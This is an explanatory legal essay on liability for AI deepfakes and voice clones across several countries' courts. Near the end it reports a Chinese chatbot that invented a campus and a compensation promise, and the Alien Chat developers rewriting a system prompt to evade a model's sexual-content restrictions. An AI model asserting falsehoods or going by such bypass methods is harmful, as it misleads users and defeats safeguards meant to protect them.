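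Rotondo made the images by uploading a photograph found online to a nudify tool, an AI service that produced naked or partly naked versions of the person. Neither the web page's operator nor the website was a party to the case, and most of the penalties rested on a section that covers people who post images or threaten to. This is the hardest of the three examples for the tool argument, because a service that undresses people in photographs has very few lawful customers. Liability might drive away the many lawful customers of a voice generator, but holding a nudify tool's operator liable would restrict little that anyone has a right to do.

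### The bookseller who did not make the video

Li was well known in China for work on education and childcare. In 2024 Li found that a culture media company was using videos to sell books on family education. The videos combined footage of Li's lectures with a synthetic voice very like Li's. A streamer had published them under a commission arrangement, and Li sued the company.

The Beijing Internet Court held the company jointly and severally liable with the streamer, even though the company could say that it had not made the video. The two had published it together to profit from selling the company's books. The platform's rules allowed the company to review what its promoters posted, but it did not check this video properly. The video used so much of Li's face and voice that the company should have asked whether Li had agreed.

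The court ordered the company to apologise and to compensate Li for economic losses and reasonable legal expenses. It dismissed the other claims, and neither side appealed. China IP Law Update's translation gives no sum or date, but MLex's *Chinese court expands voice rights to cover AI clones in e-commerce dispute* (2025) reported in August on what appears to be the same case.

This extends responsibility to whoever commissions a fake, while keeping the reason for blaming the user. The company shared the purpose, took part of the profit and could have checked the fake before customers saw it. Company C in *Yin*, by contrast, had bought a voice at a normal price and had no reason to doubt the seller. Profit alone would probably not have been enough to make the company responsible, because Company C was in business too.

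The supplement company in Mara Holt's case falls somewhere between the two. It approved the advertisement, so it could have asked questions. But the video that sold the books showed Li's face, while the supplement advertisement contains only a voice listed in a menu as "Warm Female 3". A court that applied Li's case strictly would expect the company to ask the freelancer where the voice came from, while a more lenient court would expect this only if something, such as a listener's comment, had given the company reason to wonder.

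### The cloned Biden robocall

In the best-known American case, several people and companies helped make and distribute the fake. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, 9,581 automated calls used a cloned voice of President Joe Biden to tell Democrats to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script. An acquaintance, whom Kramer described as a street magician, made the recording for $150 with software from the voice company Eleven Labs. A firm named Voice Broadcasting sent the calls using the equipment of a related company, Life Corporation, and Lingo Telecom put many of them onto the telephone network.

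The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) based the fine on false caller ID, because Kramer had made the calls appear to come from a number belonging to a local Democrat who was running a campaign for Biden. The caller ID law applies whatever a call contains, and the FCC treated the cloned voice as further evidence of his intent to deceive. Lingo, the carrier, had settled with the FCC for $1 million a month earlier, according to NHPR's *Telecom company that sent Biden ‘deepfake’ calls to NH voters* (2024), a local public radio report.

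In June 2025 a Belknap County jury acquitted Kramer of all criminal charges, although he admitted to creating the calls (NHPR, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025). He had been charged with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate (Ramer, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, 2025). His defence was partly that the national party had not sanctioned the primary and that Biden was not a declared candidate in it. Election laws can fail to cover a fake for reasons unrelated to whether someone copied a voice.

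The League of Women Voters, a voting-rights organisation, and three voters who had received the call brought a civil suit against Kramer, Lingo, Voice Broadcasting and Life. The three companies settled. Kramer never appeared, so the magistrate judge treated the allegations against him as true. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) proposed $7,500 for each voter: $500 under federal telephone law and $2,000 under state election law, both tripled because he had acted knowingly. His acquittal did not prevent this, since the statutes were different and a civil claim needs less proof. He was responsible for calls that his agents had placed, much as the Chinese bookseller was for its streamer. The court entered a default judgment on 21 November 2025, and Insurance Journal's *Political Consultant Whose AI Robocalls Mimicked Biden Defies Court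 Order* (2025) reports a total of $22,500.

This decision has limited value as precedent because nobody argued the other side, and the magistrate judge assumed without deciding that private people can sue under the part of the Voting Rights Act the League relied on. The award also went to people who had heard the fake. All three voters had realised that the caller was not Biden, and they all voted. Biden, whose voice Kramer had copied, was not a claimant, so the court had no reason to consider his rights in his voice.

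Eleven Labs was not among the companies that paid. The FCC traced the recording to its software but penalised only Kramer in that order, and the League did not sue it. No court has therefore ruled on whether the company should have stopped someone from cloning a sitting president's voice three days before a primary. Supporters of user liability can reasonably say that Kramer was held responsible without anyone needing to answer that question. But Eleven Labs was better placed than Lingo to notice the problem, because the recording imitated Biden's voice from the moment the magician made it, while a telephone carrier ordinarily passes on calls without listening to them.

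### Users who are anonymous or poor

The companies between a user and a victim often know who the user is. This answers the first half of the usual objection to relying on users, which is that victims cannot find them, or find them and collect nothing. Investigators traced the Biden calls back from carrier to customer. An industry group that tracks illegal calls identified Lingo, Lingo identified Life, and Life identified Voice Broadcasting, which had Kramer's emails with the audio file and the list of numbers to call. Life had answered the FCC's questions by 7 February, seventeen days after the calls. Generator companies can have similar records. Bloomberg reported within a week of the calls that Eleven Labs had suspended the account behind the recording, and xAI has sued a user. A platform or provider can therefore help a victim, without paying for the harm, by keeping records and handing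 them over when a court orders it.

The maker is hard to identify when no company has a record. A free website may not ask for a name, and a user who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no log with anyone. Making providers check every customer's identity would close part of the gap, but many defenders of the tool argument would object, because the satirists they want to protect sometimes need to be anonymous and a database of who made which clip of which politician would attract subpoenas.

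The objection that the maker or publisher may be unable to pay is harder to answer. Rotondo told the judge that he could not pay any penalty, and although he produced no evidence, she accepted that he was not well off. The law tolerates this risk elsewhere. For example, the seller of a crowbar does not become liable because the burglar who used it has no money. In commercial cases, Li's judgment gives the victim a second defendant, who is usually easier to find than the streamer and more likely to have assets. A victim like Cheng has no such option, because nobody hired Sun to make the pictures.

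## The view that platforms must answer for what they carry

Unlike Cheng, who knew who had made the pictures of her, many victims know only where they found the fake, so they turn to the company that runs the site. The company can be located, usually has money, and can delete a video in seconds. But a platform seldom makes the fake, so the claimant has to identify something else it did wrong. She can argue that it left the fake online after learning about it, or that it should have checked the material before publishing it.

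### Waiting for a complaint or checking first

The argument for removal after notice starts from the fact that a platform cannot tell from a video alone whether the person shown agreed to appear in it. An advertisement in which a doctor praises a slimming product looks the same whether or not the doctor consented. Once he tells the platform that he did not and gives it the video's address, the platform knows enough to act. The rule also has little effect on other users, because the platform has to examine only the posts that somebody complains about.

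The argument for a duty to check is that complaints come too late. Zheng Ning, who heads a law department at the Communication University of China, says in *Face-off over AI dramas' illegal use of personality rights* (Cao, 2026) that AI-made serials have often drawn a huge audience and earned substantial revenue by the time a platform removes them. Victims also have to find every copy themselves, including copies in private groups that they cannot open.

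Some courts have chosen a middle rule, under which a platform need not check everything but must look for copies of a fake once someone complains about it.

### Section 230 and the safe harbours of Europe and China

A safe harbour protects an intermediary from liability for other people's content, usually if the intermediary meets certain conditions. Section 230, which the US Congress passed in 1996, imposes almost no conditions. As the ABA Journal summarises it, courts may not treat a website as the publisher of information that other users provided.

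An early case established that this protection still applies after a platform receives a complaint. In 1995 somebody posted messages on America Online offering T-shirts with offensive slogans about the Oklahoma City bombing, and gave Kenneth Zeran's home telephone number. Zeran, who received abuse and death threats, argued that the company became liable once he had told it the messages were false. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit rejected the claim, reasoning that a service facing liability after every complaint would tend to delete whatever people complained about. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so America Online paid no damages.

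Victims in the United States therefore tend to sue individuals. Faith Jenkins Lattimore, a former television judge, and her husband, the singer Kenny Lattimore, counted as many as 35 YouTube videos about themselves within 30 days in 2025, most of them speculation about their marriage. They say they notified YouTube without success. They have sued the operator of one channel in Maryland, whose videos used an AI-generated narrator. In 2025, a federal jury in Florida awarded the rapper Megan Thee Stallion $75,000 against the blogger Milagro Cooper, including $50,000 for promoting an altered sexual depiction. According to the complaint, Cooper urged followers to watch a deepfake posted on X. Cooper has filed a notice of appeal.

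Section 230 does not protect a service that helped create the content, which is the issue in *Bouck v. Meta*, a case about fraudulent advertisements. It also exempts intellectual property law, and appeal courts disagree on whether that exemption covers a state's right of publicity. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held in 2007 that it covers only federal intellectual property law. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, disagreed in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). Karen Hepp, a newsreader, had found a security-camera photograph of herself in a dating advertisement on Facebook. The court revived her publicity claim by two votes to one, without deciding whether Facebook was liable. If Mara Holt sued a platform over the supplement advertisement, Section 230 could end her case at the outset in California but not in Pennsylvania.

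The safe harbour in Article 6 of the European Union's Digital Services Act protects a host from liability for illegal content it does not know about, provided that it acts quickly when it finds out. Courts may still order the host to stop an infringement. Article 8 forbids any general obligation to monitor what users post. The largest platforms, with more than 45 million monthly users in the Union, must also assess and reduce the risks their services create (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026, *Drowning in AI Slop*). The Act mentions prominent labels on realistic fakes as one way to do this, but does not strictly require them.

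Under Article 1195 of China's Civil Code, a victim who sends a platform preliminary evidence and proof of identity can require it to forward the complaint and take necessary measures, such as deletion. A platform that fails to act in time becomes jointly and severally liable with the user for the additional harm. If Holt lost $40,000 before her complaint and another $60,000 while the platform ignored it, a Chinese court could make the platform pay the $60,000, while an American platform protected by Section 230 would owe nothing.

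Article 1197 goes further and makes a platform liable if it did nothing when it knew, or should have known, that a user was infringing someone's rights. The words "should have known" allow a judge to find the platform at fault before anyone has complained.

### The Take It Down Act

In May 2025 the United States adopted a law requiring platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a way for people to request removal. On that day the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, began enforcing the requirement (FTC, 2026). After a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to remove the image and any identical copies it knows of.

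The victim does not need a court order. According to a summary in the National Law Review, her request must include her contact information and a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the image is nonconsensual. She must also sign the request and say where the image is. The platform must then make reasonable efforts to find known copies. If it does nothing, she can complain to the FTC, but the Act gives her no claim for damages against the platform.

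The known enforcement of this duty consists of letters. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson reminded 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of the deadline. The agency then wrote to 12 websites offering nudify tools, alleging that they had no process for removal requests. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026) reports that they risked civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. But the FTC told them that the letter was not a formal determination that they had broken the law. On 23 September 2026, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still told victims how to report a platform that had not removed their images within the required 48 hours.

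The letters to the nudify sites also show that a removal duty does little to stop the production of fakes. A site that added a working request form and honoured the requests would satisfy this part of the Act, even if it kept producing sexual images of other women.

The Act's criminal provisions have produced more visible results. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized the domains CFake.com and SOCFake.com, which prosecutors called the first domain seizure under the Act, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). Italian police had alerted the Americans, and French police arrested a man in Nice accused of being a CFake administrator. French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people. The seizure rested on the crime of publishing such images, so it does not show whether an ordinary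 platform that misses the deadline will be penalized.

The Act does nothing for Holt, whose voice sells pills, or for a doctor whose face appears in a fraudulent advertisement.

### Hirschhausen's second video

Eckart von Hirschhausen, a German physician and science journalist, appeared in a deepfake advertisement for a weight-loss product on Facebook. Meta removed the video after he reported it, but took down an almost identical one only after he complained again. The regional court in Frankfurt rejected his request to prohibit Meta from distributing any video with the same content.

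The Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt, an appeal court, ruled for a doctor against Meta in summary proceedings on 4 March 2025. It held that a platform that has learned of one infringement must look for others with the same meaning and delete them without a new complaint. According to heise online's *Doctor wins in court*, a copy has the same meaning even if somebody has changed its resolution, size, cropping, colours or typography, or added a caption that leaves the message intact. Meta can no longer appeal, but summary proceedings in Germany do not rule out a full trial.

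SKW Schwarz, the law firm that represented Hirschhausen and won, calls the ruling a milestone. One of its lawyers says that victims can now claim damages for copies a platform has failed to delete, though Hirschhausen had asked for an injunction, not damages.

A platform can obey such an order without judging each video from scratch. Matching software typically reduces a picture to a short code that changes little when someone crops or recolours it, then compares that code with the codes of new uploads. This catches copies of a fake that a person has already examined, but not new fakes of the same man. If the fraudsters generated a video of Hirschhausen promoting a different product, he would probably have to complain again.

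In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* (2019), the EU Court of Justice allowed national courts to order a host to remove content equivalent to a post already found illegal, but only if the differences do not force the host to make its own assessment.

The appeal court in Munich applied the same approach to fake profiles on 20 January 2026. OLG München's *Erfolgreicher Eilantrag gegen Hostprovider wegen eines Fakeprofils* (2026) concerns two claimants who, between 27 March and 2 April 2025, reported accounts that used their names or photographs. The operator, whose services include Threads, disabled the accounts only between 30 April and 6 May, after a lower court issued an injunction. The judges dismissed the operator's appeal and ordered it to pay the costs. They held that the injunction also covers essentially identical accounts that appear later at other addresses. The judgment is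 final, and the claimants did not ask for damages.

The Munich judges said that a host generally does not have to check posts before publication. They also named cases that might be decided differently, such as a person with the same name, a satirical use of a photograph, or a page that visibly belongs to a critic or a fan. They cited the Frankfurt court's 2024 decision about a false quotation attributed to the politician Renate Künast. That court had argued that victims cannot see posts in closed groups, so only the operator can find and remove all the copies. Germany's Federal Court of Justice paused the Künast case in February 2025 to wait for the EU Court's judgment in a Romanian dispute.

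### Russmedia

On 1 August 2018 an unidentified person placed an advertisement on publi24.ro, a Romanian online marketplace, saying that a woman was offering sexual services. It included real photographs of her and her telephone number. Russmedia Digital, which owns the site, removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. A court in Cluj-Napoca ordered the company to pay her €7,000. A higher court reversed that decision because it considered Russmedia a mere host, and the woman appealed. The Court of Appeal of Cluj asked the EU Court of Justice how to interpret the law.

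In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), issued on 2 December, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the marketplace is a "controller" under the General Data Protection Regulation, meaning a party that helps decide why and how personal data are processed. Before publishing, the marketplace must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data and verify whether the advertiser is the person described. If the advertiser is someone else, it must refuse the advertisement unless the person described has explicitly consented or another exemption applies. It must also try to prevent other sites from copying such advertisements. The safe harbour for hosts does not release it from these duties. The ruling binds courts throughout the Union, but the Cluj court still has to decide whether Russmedia must pay.

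This is the strictest duty to check that any of these courts has adopted. Russmedia quickly did what the notice rule requires, but the woman's number was still on other websites.

Lorna Woods, an emeritus law professor at the University of Essex, explains that the company could not claim to be publishing only on the advertiser's behalf because its terms let it copy, modify and distribute users' content and pass it on to partners. In *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, Woods (2025) points out that many other services have similar terms, allow anonymous posts and earn advertising revenue from what users upload. The judges seem to have listed these features as alternatives, so the ruling may also reach ordinary social media posts.

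No AI was involved, but the reasoning fits sexual deepfakes closely. A claim about someone's sex life is sensitive data even if it is false, and a fabricated sexual video amounts to such a claim. But the fake video in which Hirschhausen recommends a slimming product probably reveals nothing about his health, beliefs or sex life, so the duty to check beforehand may not apply to it. It may not apply to Holt's cloned voice either, unless somebody uses the clone to say something intimate about her.

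Woods also notes that the judges gave no reason for saying that these checks are not "general monitoring", which EU law forbids. A platform may have to scan every advertisement to find those that contain sensitive data. Verifying who is posting also makes anonymity hard to keep, and nobody yet knows how much proof of identity is enough. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *CJEU's Russmedia decision*, questions whether small companies and sites with many advertisements can do all this at a proportionate cost.

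National courts may take some time to settle this. The Munich judges ruled seven weeks after *Russmedia* and mentioned it only as the judgment the Federal Court of Justice had been waiting for.

### The actress in the 44-episode drama

On 23 March 2026 the Beijing Internet Court disclosed a case in which a company was held responsible for a fake it had only streamed. An actress found her face on a character in a short drama, a serial of very brief episodes made for phones. Viewers discussed online whether she had taken part. She sued the production company and the company that streamed the drama on its own video platform.

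The production company said the resemblance was a coincidence. It claimed that it had given the AI only a general description of a good-looking journalist, and that some generated faces were statistically bound to look like somebody. It added that she had suffered no harm because it had removed the material quickly when she complained. The streaming company replied that it had lawfully bought the distribution rights and had no part in making the drama.

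According to *Beijing Internet Court sides with actress in AI dispute* (Cao, 2026), the judges found that two segments of the 44-episode drama used face-swapping. The production company, citing technical problems, could not demonstrate its AI process at trial, so its account was unsupported. Judge Zhao Qi held that a face that differs slightly from the original still infringes if the public can recognise the person, and relied on viewers' comments naming the actress. The court ordered both companies to apologise on their video platforms and compensate her for her financial losses. China Daily's reports of this first-instance ruling do not mention the sum, the date of judgment or any appeal.

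A similar defence had succeeded in the "Meng Shuai" case in Chengdu, but in Beijing the producer's failure to reproduce its work counted against it. A studio that wants to argue that a likeness is coincidental now has good reason to keep its prompts, source images and intermediate files.

The streaming company lost because it had not reviewed the drama. It had acquired one finished drama of about 90 minutes and could have watched all of it, though an employee who did not know the actress might have noticed nothing. Asking the producer whose faces it had used would have been more effective, and that spring the platform Hongguo penalised a producer that could not supply enough proof of this kind. A site that receives thousands of clips an hour from strangers can do much less before publication. Judge Zhao has nevertheless encouraged reading the decision as a duty for every platform. She told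 Cao that platforms cannot use the volume of uploads as an excuse, and that better technology has raised the care the law expects of them.

The same court was more lenient with a website that sold digital models. Four organisations had together created two virtual humans, which are invented characters that appear in videos. One of them had more than 4.4 million followers. Sun, a former employee of one of the organisations, offered models of both characters for sale on the site. Two of the organisations sued Sun and the site's operator for copyright infringement and asked the court to hold the operator jointly liable.

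Only Sun had to pay. According to the court's case summary, the judges considered what kind of service the site provided, how far it intervened in the listings and whether it profited from them directly. They also considered how well known the characters were and how much attention the models attracted. They concluded that the operator had not taken part in the infringement. Sun appealed and lost.

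The case concerned copyright in invented characters, so it does not decide what a website owes a real person whose face a user has put on a model. But the court's factors help explain the different outcomes. The streaming company had chosen the drama and contracted for it, whereas Sun had put the models on a site that others used too. In *Yin*, the company whose cloud platform sold the cloned voice also owed no damages, because the court did not find it at fault.

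### India's orders and its shorter deadlines

Indian judges often order platforms to act before a trial has begun. In December 2025 the film actors NTR Jr. and R. Madhavan obtained emergency orders from the Delhi High Court against deepfakes and other uses of their identities, and the actor Shilpa Shetty obtained one from the Bombay High Court. National Law Review's *Lights, Camera, [AI] Action* (2025), written by an American law firm, reports that platforms in NTR Jr.'s case had to remove AI impersonations quickly once notified, and that the judge did not accept that a neutral host could stay out of the matter. In Shetty's case, every defendant had to delete the listed web addresses by the time the court put the order on its website. In Madhavan's, platforms also had to hand over information on the accounts responsible, including IP addresses.

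These are interim orders, so the judges have not finally decided any of the claims or awarded damages. The judge in Shetty's case relied on dignity, privacy and a person's control over her own image, as well as lost endorsement income. Some Indian orders also bind the makers of AI tools.

In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a platform loses India's safe harbour protection for failing to remove content only if it ignores a court order or a government notice. A private complaint was not enough, because a company with millions of users could not be expected to judge every complaint. Film stars can get a court order within days, but few people in Cheng's position can afford to seek one.

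Since 20 February 2026, India's amended rules for intermediaries have required platforms to carry out a court order or government notice within three hours, instead of 36. Platforms have two hours, instead of 24, to act when an individual complains about an intimate image or an impersonation, including one made with altered pictures. The shorter deadline for complaints helps people who cannot hire a lawyer, but it leaves platforms hardly any time to check whether a complaint is true. No judge reviews a government notice before it reaches the platform.

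### Lawful posts that disappear

A platform that has to decide in two hours, or 48, will sometimes delete material that nobody had a right to have removed. David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objects to the Take It Down Act for this reason. He told the ABA Journal that the Act makes services remove material before any court has found it illegal. The Act adds to the pressure to delete by protecting platforms that remove an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful. It offers no similar protection for leaving an image up, and it does not require platforms to hear from the person who posted it.

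The objection about mistaken removals is weaker for intimate images than for impersonation. The woman in the picture usually knows better than anyone whether she consented, and a mistaken removal rarely deprives the public of anything it needs. But Kamala Harris could truthfully have reported Christopher Kohls's parody as an unauthorised AI imitation, and a moderator with two hours to decide would be no more willing than a provider to defend it.

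Checks before publication produce many mistakes because they apply to every upload. Suppose a platform receives a million videos a day, of which 1,000 are unlawful fakes, and its software catches 95 per cent of the fakes but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the lawful videos. It would block 950 fakes and 9,990 lawful videos. Searching for copies of a known fake produces far fewer errors, since the software only has to recognise material a person has already judged.

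Platforms are still poor at labelling deepfakes, though they may detect more than they label. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and had experts examine 500 of them. Only 33 per cent of the deepfakes the experts identified carried a platform label, and these deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers also uploaded AI-generated files that still contained the standard hidden signals of their origin, the easiest kind to detect, and the platforms labelled 61 per cent of them. Even perfect detection would not tell a platform whether the person shown had agreed, which is usually the legal question.

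Courts can also hold a platform liable for removing too much. A Chinese user named Tang posted a couple of hundred characters of advice about holiday jobs and learning to drive. The platform's software flagged the post as unlabelled AI content, and the platform hid it and barred Tang from posting for a day. Tang denied using AI. The Beijing Internet Court accepted that the platform could check for AI content, but expected it to give some explanation of the result, since only the platform controlled the software. The company produced a registration record for its algorithm, but the judges could not connect it to the dispute. It also offered a human reviewer's view that the post lacked obvious human emotion, which they found unconvincing. They held that the company had broken its contract with Tang and ordered it to restore the post and delete the violation from its records. The company appealed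 but later withdrew the appeal, and the judgment became final.

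## The view that each company answers for its own fault

The Beijing Internet Court separately judged the website that sold Sun's models and the company that streamed the short drama, based on what each had done. Chinese judges do the same with companies that build, sell and run generators, and usually order a company to pay only if it was at fault.

Under this view, a careful company is not liable for what a careless one did. But the judge has to decide what a careful company would have done, which is difficult when a generator produces millions of outputs that nobody at the company has seen.

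### Five companies and one voice

*Yin* (case number (2023) Jing 0491 Min Chu 12142) shows the method most fully because the voice actor sued the whole supply chain, five companies in all. Three of them appear in WIPO's summary as Companies A, B and C.

Company A, a cultural media business, had commissioned the recording and owned its copyright. According to National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Designates Generative AI Case as Typical* (2025), it gave the audio to Company B, a software firm, under an agreement that let Company B use, copy and modify the data for its commercial and noncommercial products and services. Company B made the voice from Yin's recording and sold it through a fourth company's cloud service. A fifth company placed the order for Company C, which ran the app. The app fetched the finished voice over a programming interface and did no technical work on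 it.

In the Supreme People's Court's summary of the case, all five defendants infringed Yin's right in the voice because they had used it without permission, regardless of what they knew. Fault mattered only in deciding who owed damages. Companies A and B had arranged and carried out the AI processing without Yin's informed consent, so they jointly owed the 250,000 yuan. The judges based the sum on the circumstances of the infringement, the market value of similar products and the number of plays. The cloud seller and the company that placed the order were not at fault and owed nothing.

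Company C was not at fault either and did not have to pay, but it had to apologise along with Company B. Company A had to pay, and Marks & Clerk report that it had to apologise as well, but the court's own account and WIPO name only B and C. The apology was probably limited to those two because Yin asked only them to stop and apologise.

The division looks fair to the companies, but it meant Yin could collect from only two of them. If both had gone bankrupt, Yin would have collected nothing, even though three other companies had used the voice.

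The rule also gives buyers some reason not to ask questions, since a company that knows less is easier to excuse. The court limited this incentive by considering the price, because a voice that costs far less than similar products should make a buyer suspicious. A buyer would also find it harder to plead ignorance now, because the judgment has been well known in China since the Supreme People's Court selected it as a model.

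### Why the copyright licence did not cover cloning

Company B argued that it had permission because Company A owned the recording and had licensed it in broad terms. The court disagreed because the recording and the voice are subject to different rights. Copyright let Company A copy, edit or sell Yin's recorded performance, but it did not let Company A authorize others to use Yin's voice with AI. That right belongs to the speaker, so Company A could not license it, however broad the agreement.

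The difference matters because a recording contains only the sentences the actor chose to read, while a clone can read anything, including an advertisement the actor would have refused or a political message the actor opposes.

Marks & Clerk conclude that a company needs permission for the recording and the speaker's separate, express agreement to AI use. On that reading, even a clause giving the publisher "all rights in all media" would not have let it sell Mara Holt's voice unless she had also agreed to cloning.

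### The celebrity in the bookkeeping app

Each company in *Yin* had a contract, and the judges could trace the voice from one company to the next. In another case before the same court, users supplied most of the material and the company supplied the system.

The defendant ran a bookkeeping phone app. Users could also create an "AI companion" with a name, a picture and a relationship such as girlfriend, brother or mother. Many based the companion on a celebrity surnamed He and uploaded portraits of the celebrity. The software sorted the companions by relationship and recommended the He character to other users.

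The company also let users "train" the character by uploading text, portraits and animated expressions, and some users helped review the uploads. The software then screened and sorted the material, and during a chat it sent pictures of the celebrity and flirtatious phrases that fitted the topic.

The Beijing Internet Court held that the company had provided more than a neutral technical service, even though users had chosen the celebrity, uploaded the pictures and supplied the phrases. The company had used its rules and algorithms to organise and encourage users to produce the infringing material, and had then built that material into its service. The court therefore treated it as a content provider, which is liable for the content itself and cannot wait for a complaint before acting, as a host can.

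The design of the app explains this result. A user who had uploaded nothing could talk to a ready-made version of the celebrity, assembled from strangers' contributions, whereas a user who uploads a photograph to a private character gets back roughly what he put in. The company had decided what kinds of material to collect, how to sort it and whom to show it to. It would have had a much better defence if the app had kept each companion private and had no training feature.

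The court found that the company had infringed the celebrity's rights in name and likeness. It also found an infringement of general personality rights, because users could act out an intimate relationship with a real person who had never agreed to it. The company had to apologise publicly and pay for economic loss and emotional distress. It appealed but withdrew the appeal, so the judgment is final. The Supreme People's Court later also selected this case as a typical case. The Beijing court's summary omits the date and the amount awarded.

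### Ultraman and Medusa

Copyright cases about fictional characters have given courts more chances to decide how carefully a provider must run its generator than cases about real people's likenesses have. The copyright claimants want licence fees, while a person whose face or voice is copied may suffer much worse harm. But the judges had to answer the same question about how much a provider must do to control its users.

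On 8 February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held a company directly liable because its system had generated infringing images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, when users asked for them. The court ordered the company to stop and to pay 10,000 yuan, according to Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *China Trends and Developments*. The law firm Hogan Lovells says the court also expected the company to set up a complaints channel, warn users about infringement and label its output.

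The Hangzhou Internet Court reached a different legal conclusion on 25 September 2024. The platform in that case let users train add-on models, known as LoRAs. An add-on is a small file, made from pictures of one subject, that a user loads on top of a general image model so that it draws that subject, such as a particular superhero, consistently. Users had made and shared Ultraman add-ons, and the platform displayed them on its homepage under "Recommendations" and "IP Works".

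The judges found no evidence that the platform itself had supplied the infringing content, so they rejected direct infringement. They held it liable for contributing to its users' infringement, which was obvious because Ultraman was famous and the add-ons were on the homepage, and foreseeable because the add-ons made accurate copies predictable. The judges also considered that the platform earned money from memberships, rewarded users for publishing models, said in its terms of service that it would not review uploads, and had no clearly visible complaints channel.

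The platform blocked some of the material and began intellectual-property reviews only after the lawsuit started. The court took this as proof that the platform could have acted earlier. It ordered the platform to delete the infringing images and add-ons, but not everything that users had uploaded. The claimant had asked for 300,000 yuan, and the court awarded 30,000, including costs.

The claimant appealed because the court had rejected its separate unfair competition claim, but the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment on 30 December 2024. On that claim, the appeal judges counted the same late measures in the platform's favour, as a sign that its business did not depend on infringement. Improving controls after a lawsuit may therefore help to prove that a company was careless earlier, but also help to show that it had no dishonest plan.

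Li and colleagues read these cases as setting a general rule that a platform is not directly liable for what users generate, unless it supplies infringing training data, directly controls the generation or colludes with users. On that reading, the Guangzhou decision is closer to the exceptions than to the rule.

A newer case shows what a platform can do to avoid liability. On 3 November 2025 the Shanghai Jinshan District People's Court considered images of Medusa, a character from the Chinese fantasy series *Battle Through the Heavens*. A user had trained an add-on and shared the results. The court ordered the user to pay 50,000 yuan, according to the OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025), an entry in its AI incident database. The platform owed nothing, and Li and colleagues report that it had a complaints mechanism and copyright clauses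 in its user agreement, and that nothing showed it was at fault. The judgment was unpublished when they wrote, so it is unclear whether the platform had also promoted the add-on, as the Hangzhou platform had.

Add-on models matter for synthetic likeness because users can train them on photographs of a real woman as easily as on pictures of a superhero, and then reliably generate her face in any scene they request. The Hangzhou court's point about foreseeable copies would apply to her, but its point about fame might not, because a moderator who can recognise Ultraman on the homepage may not know who she is.

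### The university campus that did not exist

In December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court decided what a provider owes a user when its chatbot is wrong. A man named Liang had asked a general chatbot about university admissions, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it repeated the claim, then generated a reply stating that he would receive 100,000 yuan if the information proved wrong and suggesting that he sue in that court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

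The court dismissed the claim. An AI system is not a legal person, so it could not make a promise itself, and the company had not authorised it to make one on the company's behalf. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that Liang also had not shown that the false information affected his decisions. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

The court's choice between strict liability and fault liability matters most to other victims. The judges held that a generative AI system is a service, not a product, because it has no standardised, stable quality that an inspector could check. Product liability therefore did not apply, and Liang had to show that the company was at fault. The judges also reasoned that strict liability would overburden providers and hold back innovation. If other courts adopt this reasoning, Holt will find it hard to argue that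 a voice generator is defective because it readily imitates her.

According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), the court then divided the provider's duty of care into three parts. Providers must strictly review harmful and illegal content. They must tell users clearly that the system may be wrong, with conspicuous warnings when a question concerns someone's safety or property, and use industry-standard technical measures to make the system as reliable as the market average. Services for health care, counselling or emotional companionship must meet higher requirements.

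This company had placed warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat window. It had completed the state's security filing and could show several layers of safeguards. The court found these measures sufficient.

### Tools built for the purpose

Some AI tools, unlike general chatbots, have few lawful uses. Two companies ran an AI tool that wrote invented product recommendations for a social media platform. A court in Hangzhou treated this as unfair competition and ordered the companies to stop the service and pay 100,000 yuan. The only details come from OECD's *China's First AI-Generated Fake Review Case Ruled*, a machine-written database entry that omits the court's name, the date of the ruling and whether anyone appealed.

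The tool's makers still paid, even though customers presumably chose to publish the posts. The case also supports a claim against the operator of a nudify tool, because there too the harmful output is what the customer pays for. Sexual images of a real person would also fall under personality rights, which protect the victim directly, whereas the unfair-competition claim protected the platform and its users' trust.

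The case against the developers of Alien Chat, a companion app, is the clearest example of a company that removed a safeguard on purpose. The developers went to prison. The case concerned sexual conversations between users and AI characters, and prosecutors did not accuse the developers of copying any real person.

According to the Yangtse Evening Post's (2026) report of the first-instance judgment, the defendants connected their app to a foreign language model, then wrote and revised its system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a user types anything) to get round the model's restrictions on sexual content. The app, which opened in June 2023, ranked popular characters and rewarded the users who created them. By the time police detained the developers in April 2024, it had about 116,000 registered users, including 24,000 who paid, and had taken more than 3.63 million yuan in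 membership fees.

Investigators sampled 12,495 chats by 150 paying users and classified 3,618 (29 per cent) as obscene. Those chats came from 141 of the 150 users, which makes it hard to blame them on a few customers misusing the app.

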